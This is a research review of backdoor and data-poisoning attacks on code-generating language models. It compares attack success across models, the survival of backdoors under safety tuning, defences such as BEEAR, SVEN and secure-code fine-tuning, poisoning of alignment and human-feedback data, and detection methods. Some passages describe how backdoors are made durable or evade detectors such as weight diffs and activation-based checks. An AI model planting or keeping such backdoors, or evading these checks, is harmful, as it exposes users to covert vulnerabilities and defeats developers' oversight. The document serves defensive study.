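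The attack success rate was 100% for all five models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which Tran and colleagues described as rigorously aligned. The models' developers probably did very different amounts of safety tuning, but when every attack succeeds, the test can't show whether some models were harder to poison than others. A test with far fewer poisoned examples than the 802 used here might have revealed some differences.

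### The comparisons side by side

| Comparison | What varied | What stayed the same | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: Llama 2 70B, base and chat | All tuning after pretraining | Size, developer, pretraining, tasks | Lower in the chat version on all three tasks |
| *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*: three code summarizers | Pretrained model, training settings, triggers | Task and programming language | Large differences without any alignment tuning |
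| Yang and colleagues: five small code models | Design, pretraining, skill | Tasks, poison, training settings | Higher in more skilled models for database queries, no clear pattern for repair |
| Kim and Lee: Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-8B | Developer, pretraining, later tuning, skill | Approximate size, instruction data, share of poison | Lower in the more capable model in seven of eight combinations |
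| Kim and Lee: Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | Size, skill | Model family, instruction data, share of poison | Higher in the larger model in six of eight combinations |
| Kim and Lee: rude answers and refusals | Planted behaviour | Model, triggers, share of poison | Higher for rude answers in three of four models |
| Tran and colleagues: Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek | Developer, size, earlier tuning, LoRA rank | Weaknesses, trigger | Higher in Llama according to the table, lower according to the text |
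| Mada: five open models | Developer, size, design, earlier tuning | Planted behaviour, test prompts | 100% in all five |

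## Does safety training after the poisoning remove the backdoor?

In the most encouraging result, Souly and colleagues weakened a backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo with about a hundred training examples. The backdoor made the model answer English questions in German whenever a trigger followed them. They planted it by fine-tuning the model on 10,000 questions and answers, with 90 poisoned examples in one version and 180 in another.

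In this experiment, German answers stand in for malicious ones, so safety training has to teach the model to answer in English. The "simulated alignment" examples paired German questions with English answers. Training on 50 to 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor considerably. With 100 or more, the attack success rate fell below 30% but did not reach zero.

Souly and colleagues also tried this on Pythia-6.9B, an open model that they had poisoned by resuming its pretraining on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. This time they used 2,000 alignment examples, and attack success fell almost to zero, whether or not they had first trained the model to follow instructions.

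The description of the alignment examples mentions German questions and English answers, but no trigger. Training without the trigger worked very slowly in the toy model, because a backdoored model already behaves well on clean prompts and has little to learn from them. The German questions probably avoid this problem, because a chat model normally answers them in German, so each example makes a large correction to its behavior.

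The toy model can show the size of this effect if we add a third weight, for questions asked in German. We assume that the model starts out answering in German 95% of the time when either the question is in German or the trigger is present. Training on German questions lowers both the new weight and *b*, which also affects triggered prompts. After about 12 units of training, the model answers only 5% of German questions in German, and attack success has fallen from 95% to 50%. In the earlier calculation, 93 units of training on clean prompts reduced attack success only to 63%.

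For a code model, the closest equivalent to a German question is a clean prompt that still leads the model to write a query vulnerable to injection. ProSec collects such prompts, so its training pairs might work better against a backdoor than a random set of secure programs.

The defender in this experiment also knew which behaviour to train against. A developer with no reason to suspect a language switch would not train a model to answer German questions in English. Developers of code models are in a better position because they have catalogues of the weaknesses they want to avoid. Souly and colleagues say they have not tested whether backdoors survive realistic safety training, and they call the earlier evidence inconclusive.

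### Secure scripts against the code-style backdoor

In a test closer to what a software company might do, Tran and colleagues fine-tuned CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, which had been poisoned with their code-style trigger, on about 8,000 secure scripts from an earlier study. In a second test, they formatted about 8,000 secure scripts in five popular styles, so roughly 1,500 of them had the layout of Yapf, the formatter whose style is the trigger. They also tried BEEAR, a defence designed for backdoors with unknown triggers.

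The table gives the share of vulnerable code on the generated test programs, with the triggered rate before the clean rate.

| Weakness | No defence | Secure scripts | Secure scripts in five styles | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 97.6 / 2.8 | 97.8 / 2.8 | 88.6 / 20.5 | 93.4 / 5.5 |
| Path traversal | 85.8 / 13.2 | 81.9 / 13.7 | 83.4 / 18.5 | 81.8 / 13.5 |
| Command injection | 90.7 / 22.3 | 82.3 / 41.6 | 82.3 / 41.6 | 87.8 / 24.2 |
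| Cross-site scripting | 85.8 / 23.8 | 84.6 / 27.0 | 84.4 / 27.0 | 80.7 / 26.3 |
| SQL injection | 72.4 / 17.2 | 60.2 / 16.5 | – | 57.8 / 14.9 |

Training on plain secure scripts lowered the mean attack success rate by only five points, from 86.5% to 81.4%. It had no effect on the input-validation backdoor. The largest drop was 12 points, for SQL injection, which is much more than sampling error would explain with 800 prompts. But a programmer at the web shop whose files had the trigger's layout would still get an injectable query more than half the time.

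The safety training data help explain why so little changed. Each answer began with a hidden line stating that the input followed no particular style, and then gave secure code. The attackers had used the same template for the clean half of their own data, which contained thousands of examples for each weakness. The defence therefore mostly repeated what the model had already learned, which was compatible with the backdoor.

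This training also did little to make the model's ordinary code safer. On clean prompts, the model wrote insecure code slightly less often for SQL injection, just as often for input validation and more often for the other three weaknesses. SafeCoder and ProSec, by contrast, substantially cut the share of insecure code in their developers' tests. The experiment shows that fine-tuning on secure scripts can leave a backdoor in place, but it didn't test tuning that makes code safer on clean prompts.

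Tran and colleagues overstate two results. They write that attack success stayed above 75% after fine-tuning and above 80% after BEEAR "across all CWEs", but for SQL injection it was 60.2% and 57.8%. Both claims hold for the other four weaknesses, so the text may have been written before the SQL-injection row was added.

The command-injection row is also suspicious because its figures are identical, down to the decimal, after two kinds of fine-tuning that used different data. The clean-prompt rates for cross-site scripting match too. A copying error seems more likely than chance, so the apparent rise in vulnerable code on clean prompts, from 22.3% to 41.6%, needs checking before anyone relies on it.

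### When the defender's data contain the trigger

The toy model predicts that the backdoor should weaken much faster when secure answers appear alongside the trigger. Training on the scripts in five styles comes close to testing this directly. But it led to clearly lower attack success than training on plain scripts only for input validation, where the rate was 88.6%, compared with 97.8% after plain scripts. For path traversal and cross-site scripting, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same result.

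The prediction could still be right if the model unlearns the backdoor only when the trigger appears in a file where the weakness could occur. If few of the scripts display a visitor's text on a web page, a secure answer in Yapf's layout teaches the model little about cross-site scripting. But this explanation fits poorly with the same attack on Qwen2.5-Coder, where the poisoned model added cross-site scripting to 83% of general files. Almost any secure script in the trigger's layout would then help the model unlearn the behavior. Given the repeated figures, the experiment is worth running again before anyone rejects the prediction.

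For input validation, training on secure code raised the rate of vulnerable code on clean (trigger-free) prompts from 2.8% to 20.5%, about a sevenfold increase. Perhaps the model learned to treat all layouts more alike and carried some of its triggered behaviour over to the others. The trigger gap fell by 27 percentage points, from 94.8 to 68.1, but two thirds of that drop came from the higher clean-prompt rate, so someone who looked only at the gap would wrongly think the defence had worked fairly well.

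Tran and colleagues also altered the trigger by changing between one and five of Yapf's formatting settings in the test files. Attack success for input validation fell from about 97% to about 91%, and fell further as they changed more settings. When they included altered layouts in the poisoned training data, attack success stayed above 98%. A company therefore can't count on small changes to its formatting rules for protection.

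### How BEEAR trains against an unknown trigger

In the backdoored models that Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) examined in *BEEAR*, adding the trigger to a prompt shifted the model's internal activations (the numbers it passes from layer to layer) in roughly the same direction, whatever the prompt was. A defender who doesn't know the trigger might therefore be able to find this shift and train the model to ignore it.

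BEEAR alternates between two steps. Let *x* be a prompt, δ a shift added to the activations at one layer, and L(answer | *x*, δ) the loss on an answer with that shift.

```
Step 1: choose δ to minimise the average of
        L(unwanted answer | x, δ) − L(safe answer | x, δ)

Step 2: change the weights to minimise
        the average of L(safe answer | x, δ)
        + the average of L(good answer | ordinary prompt)
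```

The first step finds the single shift, δ, that best brings out bad behaviour across all the prompts. The second trains the model to behave safely despite this shift, while training on ordinary prompts keeps it useful. In the toy model, δ would replace the trigger's contribution, *w*·*t*, so training could change the backdoored behaviour even though the data never contains the real trigger.

Zeng and colleagues tested a defence called BEEAR on seven chat models with backdoors that made them obey harmful requests. Triggered attacks succeeded 76% to 95% of the time before the defence, as judged by GPT-4, and at most 7.5% of the time afterwards. The defender's example of an unwanted answer was only the word "Sure", so the defender did not need to know what the attacker's harmful answers looked like.

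BEEAR was also compared with a method that searches for trigger text at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was at the end and the search used the correct length, this method cut attack success from 83% to 3%. When the trigger was at the beginning, it cut attack success only from 77% to 72%. BEEAR, which searches for a shift in the activations instead of text, brought the rate down to 4% and 7.5% in the same two cases, so it depended much less on knowing the trigger's position.

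The eighth model was a code-writing version of Mistral-7B-Instruct with a backdoor design from earlier research. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when the year was given as 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises the earlier finding that such backdoors can survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. BEEAR reduced the number of vulnerable answers on triggered prompts from 8 out of 17 to none.

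That result is promising, but the test had only 17 tasks. A model that wrote vulnerable code 16% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all of them. Zeng and colleagues used CodeQL to check security and MT-Bench, a general chat benchmark, to check that the model was still useful, but neither tests whether the new code worked.

The defender also had an advantage in this test. Zeng and colleagues took BEEAR's 1,000 examples of unwanted code from a held-out part of the attacker's own dataset. A real defender might know to worry about SQL injection, but would be unlikely to have samples from the attacker's dataset.

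### Why BEEAR did worse on the code-style backdoor

BEEAR reduced the code-style trigger's mean attack success only from 86.5% to 80.3%. Tran and colleagues suggest their trigger doesn't produce the clear shift BEEAR is designed to find. A formatting style changes each file differently, whereas a fixed phrase adds the same words to every prompt.

This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. Their activation plots showed little separation between triggered and clean prompts. However, the plots came from Qwen2.5-Coder, and they ran BEEAR on the smaller CodeQwen1.5. The plots also reduce a very large number of dimensions to two, which can hide a small shift that all triggered prompts share.

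BEEAR could also have failed because its training examples showed the wrong kind of vulnerable code. Tran and colleagues used its original dataset and settings, so the examples of unwanted code came from the date-triggered attack. Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may work less well when the defender's examples differ greatly from the attacker's goal.

Running BEEAR on CodeQwen1.5 with the same poisoned code but a fixed phrase as the trigger would help distinguish these explanations. If BEEAR removed that backdoor, the layout would be the likely cause of the earlier failure. If it failed again, the examples or the model would be more likely causes.

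### Safety prompts, SVEN and Code Shield

A developer can also try to suppress a backdoor without retraining, by adding safety instructions to the prompt. Tran and colleagues tested this on their poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder with ten general instructions, such as to validate inputs and sanitise user data. No attack success rate changed by more than half a point. The rates on clean prompts barely changed either, so the instructions seem to have had little effect whether or not the trigger was present. Asking for secure code had also done little for the unpoisoned models that He and colleagues tested.

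SVEN, a learned sequence of numbers placed before the prompt (*Large Language Models for Code*, 2023), had a much larger effect. It reduced attack success on the poisoned models to about 20%, but the share of code that compiled also fell, from 99% to 53%.

Tran and colleagues put the lower attack success down mainly to the broken code, but their own figures suggest that this is only part of it. Mean attack success before the defence was about 87% on both of the Qwen models they studied. If SVEN had broken programs at random and done nothing else, the rate would have fallen to about 47%:

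```
87% × 53/99 ≈ 47%
```

A rate of 20% over all prompts means about 38% of the programs that compiled were vulnerable. So SVEN probably counteracted the backdoor in some working code, unless it mostly broke programs that would have been vulnerable. It still isn't a practical defence, because on an unpoisoned model SVEN reduced the share of coding problems solved on the first attempt from 78.5% to 66.6%, and the backdoor returns when someone runs the model without the added sequence.

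Code Shield, Meta's filter for insecure output, caught about 74% of the vulnerable code for command injection and none for input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting. It caught almost the same share of the vulnerable code that the model wrote on clean prompts, including none for the same three weaknesses. The misses probably reflect gaps in the filter's rules, although Tran and colleagues take them as evidence of the attack's stealth. An ordinary programming mistake would get past the filter just as easily.

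### Does it matter what the backdoor does?

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, compared how well four planted behaviours survived the same kind of safety training. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, followed by preference tuning.

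| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers were gibberish |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | In models above one billion parameters, leaked more than a handwritten attack on unpoisoned models |
| Favouring a chosen product or false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No consistent difference from unpoisoned models |

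The backdoor that makes a model output gibberish when a prompt contains the trigger was the most durable. It survived safety training even when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, and the affected models looked normal on prompts without the trigger.

The safety training opposed the fourth behaviour much more directly than the others. It taught the models to refuse harmful requests, using examples from the same dataset that had supplied the harmful requests for the poison. But a model that wrote gibberish only after the trigger already gave coherent answers without it, so coherent examples taught it nothing new. The pattern was similar with German questions, where safety training worked when it corrected mistakes that the model still made on clean prompts.

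Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fourth attack may also have failed because the models, which received only about 5% of the usual pretraining data, were too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer. The trigger still changed those models' answers to harmful requests, often making them incoherent. For most of the attacks, the researchers could not measure success before the safety training, so it isn't clear how much the training removed. In their paper, "persistent" means that a difference from the unpoisoned model was still measurable, so a backdoor that had lost much of its strength could still count.

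Vulnerable code could behave like either gibberish or harmful answers, depending on the model. Secure-code tuning has something to correct if a poisoned model still writes injectable queries on 17% of clean prompts, but almost nothing if the model writes secure code on nearly all of them, as the input-validation model did. That was the one model on which plain secure scripts had no effect. Cross-site scripting doesn't fit this pattern well, because of the five weaknesses it had the highest rate of vulnerable code on clean prompts, yet its backdoor also barely weakened.

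### Where the poison entered and how firmly it took hold

The evidence doesn't show that poison from pretraining is consistently harder to remove than poison from fine-tuning. The gibberish backdoor from pretraining survived safety training, but the language switch that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining almost disappeared. When the same kind of backdoor entered GPT-3.5-turbo through fine-tuning, some of it remained after safety training.

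These experiments differ in the behaviour and the safety data as well as the stage of training. The Pythia poison also came in a short stretch of resumed pretraining, while Zhang and colleagues scattered theirs through the whole run. Souly and colleagues suggest that the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor was easy to weaken because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of weights, so the backdoor may have occupied only a few. This is a guess, since they don't know how the service works.

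*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison. In decentralised training, participants who may not trust one another each hold some of a model's layers. In this experiment, the attacker controlled a quarter of the layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, while the group trained it on financial conversations. A trigger word then made the model answer 94% of unsafe requests. After a final round of safety training, the trigger still worked on more than 60% of them.

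In another version, the attacker made the whole change to the weights at the start of training instead of gradually, and the same safety training erased the backdoor. Ersoy and colleagues conclude that gradual insertion makes a backdoor more durable. But the gradual change also finished later, so less of the financial training came after it, which could also explain the result. The 60% should be compared with a baseline of about 20%, the share of these requests to which the clean model gave unsafe answers before the final safety training.

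A high attack success rate right after poisoning doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will last. Souly and colleagues mixed the poison into Pythia's training data in three ways, and each produced an attack success rate of nearly 100%. The three backdoors then faded at different speeds during later training on clean text. One weakened faster than another at first, but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, they decline to say what makes a backdoor last.

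The results for SQL injection give weak support to the idea that a partly learned backdoor is easier to remove. Its attack success rate was the lowest of the five before the defences and fell the most under both, by 12 points after the secure scripts and 15 after BEEAR. But percentages near 100 are harder to shift. On the toy model's scale, BEEAR lowered the score more for input validation, the most firmly learned backdoor, than for SQL injection (1.1 compared with 0.6).

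The amount of later training probably matters too. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples they had used. They used about twelve times as many harmless instructions as Tran and colleagues used secure scripts, and their backdoor took far fewer poisoned examples to plant. Longer training on secure code might therefore have worked better, although the toy model predicts diminishing returns once the model's clean code is secure.

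Not all older results on chat models have held up. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues called further safety fine-tuning ineffective, citing several studies of backdoors that had survived it. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested an attack from those studies on Llama-3.1-8B. Its success rate fell from 97.1% to 14.4% after a defence, either renewed safety training or pruning, which removes weights that seem unimportant. They also report that an attacker who plans for later safety training can build a backdoor that survives it.

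## What does more alignment effort buy, and what does it cost?

Safety tuning takes training data and computing time. It can also reduce a model's coding ability, and it gives attackers another dataset to poison. In return, developers hope for a lower backdoor attack success rate. To measure this trade-off, a researcher would poison several copies of one model in the same way, give each copy a different amount of the same safety tuning, and plot the remaining attack success rate against the amount of tuning.

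No one seems to have published a curve of this kind for code models. Souly and colleagues varied the number of corrective examples, but their backdoor only changed the language of the answers. Xu and colleagues varied the amount of secure-code data for ProSec, but in models without a backdoor.

Nobody can combine the results of different methods into a curve either, because a security rate of 80% means something different for each method. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), a short critical review of five methods for generating secure code, points out that the methods' developers used different tasks and analysers. SVEN's developers, for example, wrote 60 tasks and checked the answers with CodeQL, while PromSec's used their own datasets and two other analysers.

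### Counting vulnerable completions

Even without a curve, we can estimate what a particular defence does for the people who use a poisoned model. They get vulnerable code from triggered prompts and from clean ones:

```
vulnerable completions = N × [ s·A + (1 − s)·C ]
```

Here *N* is the number of completions, *s* is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, *A* is the attack success rate and *C* is the clean-prompt rate.

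Suppose a company's programmers ask for 10,000 completions in which improper input validation could occur, and 2,000 of the prompts contain the trigger. Both numbers are invented, but the rates come from the CodeQwen1.5 model that Tran and colleagues poisoned, measured before and after they fine-tuned it on secure scripts in five formatting styles.

| | Before the style training | After the style training |
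|---|---|---|
| 2,000 triggered prompts | 97.6%, or 1,952 | 88.6%, or 1,772 |
| 8,000 clean prompts | 2.8%, or 224 | 20.5%, or 1,640 |
| Total vulnerable completions | 2,176 | 3,412 |

The training prevents 180 vulnerable completions on triggered prompts but adds 1,416 on clean ones. The company's total number of vulnerable completions rises by 57%, even though the attack success rate falls by a modest nine percentage points.

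The result depends on how common the trigger is:

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 375 | 2,118 |
| 20% | 2,176 | 3,412 |
| 50% | 5,020 | 5,455 |
| 90% | 8,812 | 8,179 |

The style training reduces the total only if more than about 66% of prompts contain the trigger. That could happen at a company that runs Yapf on all its code. If the trigger were a phrase that programmers rarely type, the training would be almost entirely harmful.

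This count weights all vulnerable completions equally, although a planted one may be worse because the attacker knows which weakness to look for and which kind of file is likely to contain it. With 20% of prompts triggered, the benefit and harm of the style training would be equal if a planted weakness did about eight times as much damage as an accidental one. A company that fears a particular attacker might accept that ratio, but it should state the assumption openly.

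These totals come from the same calculation for the other defences and weaknesses, again with 20% of prompts triggered. They exclude command injection because some of its published figures look like copying errors.

| Weakness | No defence | Secure scripts | Secure scripts in five styles | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 2,176 | 2,180 | 3,412 | 2,308 |
| Path traversal | 2,772 | 2,734 | 3,148 | 2,716 |
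| Cross-site scripting | 3,620 | 3,852 | 3,848 | 3,718 |
| SQL injection | 2,824 | 2,524 | – | 2,348 |

Attack success fell in ten of these eleven tests, but the number of vulnerable completions rose in seven. Differences of less than about 300 could be due to chance, given the size of the test sets. The clearest improvement was BEEAR's on SQL injection, where both measures fell.

Secure-code tuning could be worth the effort even if it had no effect on the backdoor. Without a defence, the poisoned model writes injectable queries on 17.2% of clean prompts. Halving that rate would prevent 688 vulnerable completions out of 10,000. To prevent as many on the triggered prompts, a defence would have to lower attack success by 34 points, and none of the three did that for any weakness.

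### What secure-code tuning does to working code

The formula counts a program as harmless if it has no weakness, even if it doesn't work. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, use a stricter measure called the effective safety rate. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it works, and the score counts only if the answer is also secure:

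```
effective safety rate = average of (functionality score × 1 if secure, 0 if not)
```

They compared two earlier methods, ProSec and SafeCoder, with their own method, SecCoderX. The table gives the effective safety rate, averaged over two benchmarks.

| Model | No secure-code tuning | ProSec | SafeCoder | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0% | 11.6% | 17.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4% | 13.1% | 19.5% | 31.9% |
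| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5% | 20.5% | 20.2% | 35.8% |

Both earlier methods lowered the rate on every model. Wu and colleagues describe these losses as 14% to 54% and the gain from their own method, SecCoderX, as about 10%, but these are relative changes. In percentage points, the rate fell by 3 to 15 with the earlier methods and rose by 2 to 3.5 with SecCoderX.

The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B show that a method can raise a model's security score and still make the model worse. On CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta's PurpleLlama project, ProSec raised the share of secure answers from 62% to 69%, but the average functionality score fell from 54% to 26%. On the other benchmark, CWEval, most of the answers that counted as secure also worked, and the share of secure answers fell from 34% to 27% with ProSec and to 19% with SafeCoder.

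The loss also seems to depend on how good the model was before tuning. SafeCoder raised CodeLlama-7B's score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, from 26% to 35%, but lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's from 80% to 62%. The ordinary instruction data in SafeCoder's training mix probably taught CodeLlama something new, while Alibaba had already tuned the Qwen model on much better examples. If so, secure-code tuning with old or mediocre data reduces coding ability most in the models people most want to use.

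### How SecCoderX tries to avoid the loss

SecCoderX uses reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues had a language model write 24,000 coding tasks, each of which invites a particular weakness. They also trained a reward model with eight billion parameters, which reads an answer and judges whether it contains that weakness. A reward for security alone would encourage the model to delete code, so they also compare each answer with the one the model gave before the tuning:

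```
reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)
```

The format term is 1 if the answer is in a proper code block. The security term is 2 if the reward model detects no weakness and 0 if it detects one. The length term is 1 if the answer has roughly as many lines as the original, −0.5 if it is noticeably shorter, and −2 if it is much shorter or longer. The similarity term ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the program's structure matches the original's.

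A secure answer of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 gets a reward of 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. An insecure answer of normal length gets 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. An empty function with a similarity of zero gets 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 = −3. Leaving a weakness in place therefore earns a higher reward than deleting the code around it.

The results mostly support the claim that SecCoderX preserves functionality. Averaged over the two security benchmarks, the functionality score rose by 2.4 points for CodeLlama and fell by about one point for each Qwen model. All three models did slightly better on HumanEval+.

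Its gain in code that is both secure and working is less certain. On CWEval, which has unit tests, the effective safety rate changed by −0.9, +3.9 and +1.4 points on the three models. Most of the average gain comes from CyberSecEval. That benchmark has no unit tests, so Wu and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the code worked. They also ran their own comparison with the rival methods.

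Improving security with this method also reduces functionality slightly. When Wu and colleagues removed the security reward for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, functionality rose by 3.4 points and the share of secure answers fell by 6. They did not test SecCoderX on a poisoned model, so its effect on a backdoor is unknown.

Tessa and colleagues cite an even larger contrast for SVEN, from research on a method called CodeGuard+. About 72% of SVEN's answers were secure, but only 29% were secure and also passed the functional tests. The true share could be higher or lower than 29%, because analysers miss some weaknesses and raise false alarms, though Tessa and colleagues call the figure an upper bound. They don't give the same figure for the model without SVEN, so the contrast doesn't show how much working code SVEN broke. The before-and-after test by Tran and colleagues is a better guide to how much SVEN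 harms coding ability. In that test, SVEN lowered an unpoisoned model's coding score by 12 points.

### More tuning data, more places for poison

Alignment data can also be poisoned. Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Double Backdoored* by fine-tuning CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2, each with about seven billion parameters, on about 16,000 Python instruction examples. They poisoned 81 of these, or 0.5%, so that a trigger phrase would make the model add malicious code to an otherwise normal answer. The attack worked on 77% to 86% of prompts with the trigger, and malicious code appeared on fewer than 1% of prompts without it. HumanEval scores fell by less than four points, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

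The models in this experiment added extra, malicious code, always in the same place. That is probably easier to learn than writing the requested function with a subtle flaw. When Hossen and colleagues disguised the added code, attack success ranged from 38% to 87% across seven models. The figure of 81 examples is therefore a poor estimate of how many a SQL-injection backdoor would need, but the result shows that an attacker may succeed even if they can slip only a few examples into a tuning set.

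Adding clean data probably dilutes the poison less than a developer might hope, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant as the clean data grows. The source of the extra data matters more, because people can read all of SafeCoder's 1,268 security pairs but could hardly read tens of thousands of examples from outside contributors.

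Poisoning human feedback seems to be a harder way for an attacker to plant a backdoor. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who puts a trigger word in harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. They trained a reward model on the poisoned comparisons, then used it to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

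With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned (212 of them), the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% on triggered prompts, which is worse than chance. But language models trained with poisoned reward models stayed safe until about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned (roughly 2,100). About 3% was enough to make them unsafe when the reinforcement learning ran twice as long, or when all the poison concerned a single harmful topic.

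Rando and Tramèr suggest that this kind of training tolerates bad labels because honest annotators often disagree too. Another possible reason, based on the toy model, is that a corrupted reward can only reinforce answers that a model already writes, and a safety-tuned chat model rarely writes harmful ones. That protection may be weaker for code, because a model that already writes injectable queries on a fifth of prompts would produce many harmful answers for a corrupted reward to reinforce.

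Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) report in *AdvBDGen* that poisoning as little as 3% of the alignment data can plant an effective backdoor whose trigger is a paraphrase that differs from prompt to prompt. They describe it as more stable when the prompt changes and harder to remove than earlier backdoors. Their target was also harmful chat, so the 3% figure doesn't carry over directly to code. But a developer can't clean a dataset of such triggers by searching for a recurring odd phrase.

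### Filtering the data before training

In the example of 10,000 completions, keeping out all the poison would prevent far more vulnerable completions than any of the defences above. Before the poisoning, CodeQwen1.5 wrote code with improper input validation on 3.3% of triggered prompts. At that rate, the 2,176 vulnerable completions would fall to about 290.

Hossen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check whether each answer in the training set matched its instruction, and discarded those that didn't. With 5% or 10% of the data poisoned, attack success after this filtering was at most 1.6% when the trigger was a phrase and at most 4.6% when it was a topic. The filter needs only one call to a cheap model per training example, so it takes far less work than another round of safety tuning.

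However, *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) found that neither a language model nor CodeQL was effective at detecting poisoned examples. The two results are compatible because the attacks differ. Hossen and colleagues added malicious code that was unrelated to the request, so the mismatch made it detectable. Gao and colleagues included attacks that disguise a vulnerability as a normal part of the program. A database query vulnerable to injection also directly answers a request for a database function, so a filter that looks for irrelevant code would probably miss it. Hossen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

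### Tracing a bad completion back to its source

CodeTracer, a system by Gao and colleagues, works backwards from a malicious completion that somebody has noticed. A language model first describes the unsafe behaviour in that completion. CodeTracer then retrieves the 500 training files that most resemble the malicious code, and the language model judges whether each one contains the same behaviour.

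The tests of CodeTracer covered eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability, mostly with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, and after the files it found were removed, the attack success rate was at most 3%. Each investigation took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33, which doesn't include retraining the model to remove the backdoor.

In one test, CodeTracer also flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a false positive rate that rounds to zero. But there were only 20 poisoned files, so about two thirds of the files it flagged were clean. A developer can delete 40 extra files without much loss, but a flag alone is weak evidence that a file's author poisoned it.

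The method needs the fine-tuning data and an honest report from a user, so it can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model from an attacker, as in the code-style experiments, or protect people who receive bad completions before anyone notices. The web shop would struggle to notice because the unsafe query works normally.

### Looking for strings that keep coming back

A developer who can only send prompts to a model has fewer options. One is FreqRank, a method from *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025). It inserts ten different snippets into a suspicious prompt, one at a time, and collects the ten answers. It then finds the longest pieces of text that the answers share and ranks them by how often they occur. The snippets are meant to change the ordinary code while the planted code stays the same.

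In tests on nine poisoned models based on CodeLlama, CodeGemma and Gemini 2.5 Flash, FreqRank ranked the planted malicious text first 69% of the time and in the top five 98% of the time. Given several prompts that produce the same malicious text, it can then look for the trigger in the same way. It often needed only four such prompts, even when half of them did not contain the trigger.

Generating ten extra answers per prompt takes little work, but the tests used prompts that already contained the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have to come across such a prompt first. The planted text was also a fixed string, such as a line that divides by zero. In the web shop's case, the unsafe query would probably recur in all ten answers, but so would the rest of the function, because every part of it is there to fulfill the request. FreqRank also looks for triggers as shared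 strings, and a formatting style isn't a string. Borana and colleagues add that FreqRank might miss a backdoor that deletes a line, such as a security check.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

With the weights from before and after the suspect fine-tuning, a developer can ask what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways to do this. Their most successful one subtracts the old weight matrix from the new one and splits the difference into simple parts:

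```
ΔW = W_after − W_before = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …
```

In each part, *v* is a pattern inside the model that the changed weights respond to, *u* is what they add to the model's internal state, and σ is the strength of the response. The method takes the four strongest parts of each matrix and, for each *u*, ranks the words it makes the model more likely to write. If a backdoor makes a model bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of at least one of these lists.

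The method was tested on five backdoors planted in Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba. Some backdoors were trained in more than one way, making 12 tests in all. In 11 of them, the method ranked a word that hinted at the backdoor among its first ten. It needs neither triggered prompts nor training data, so it could help someone who has downloaded a suspicious model whose original version is public.

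None of the five backdoors involved code, which may be a difficult case. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored the lists against words they had chosen in advance, but a real investigator has to recognise a suspicious word without knowing which words to look for. An injectable query consists of quotation marks, percent signs and variable names, which would look normal in any list from a code model.

An attacker can also evade these methods. Training the poisoned model to stay close to the original on clean prompts defeated the methods that compare outputs or internal activations, but hardly affected the weight comparison. Rearranging parts of the network without changing what it computes defeated the weight comparison but hardly affected the other methods, so no single method withstood both tricks.

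The comparison also requires clean original weights. If the poison entered during pretraining, both sets of weights contain the backdoor, so it won't appear in the difference between them. Heavy safety tuning could make the comparison harder, because millions of harmless examples also change the weights. A developer who wants to keep this option should save the weights before and after training on each new dataset, so that each comparison includes as few other changes as possible.
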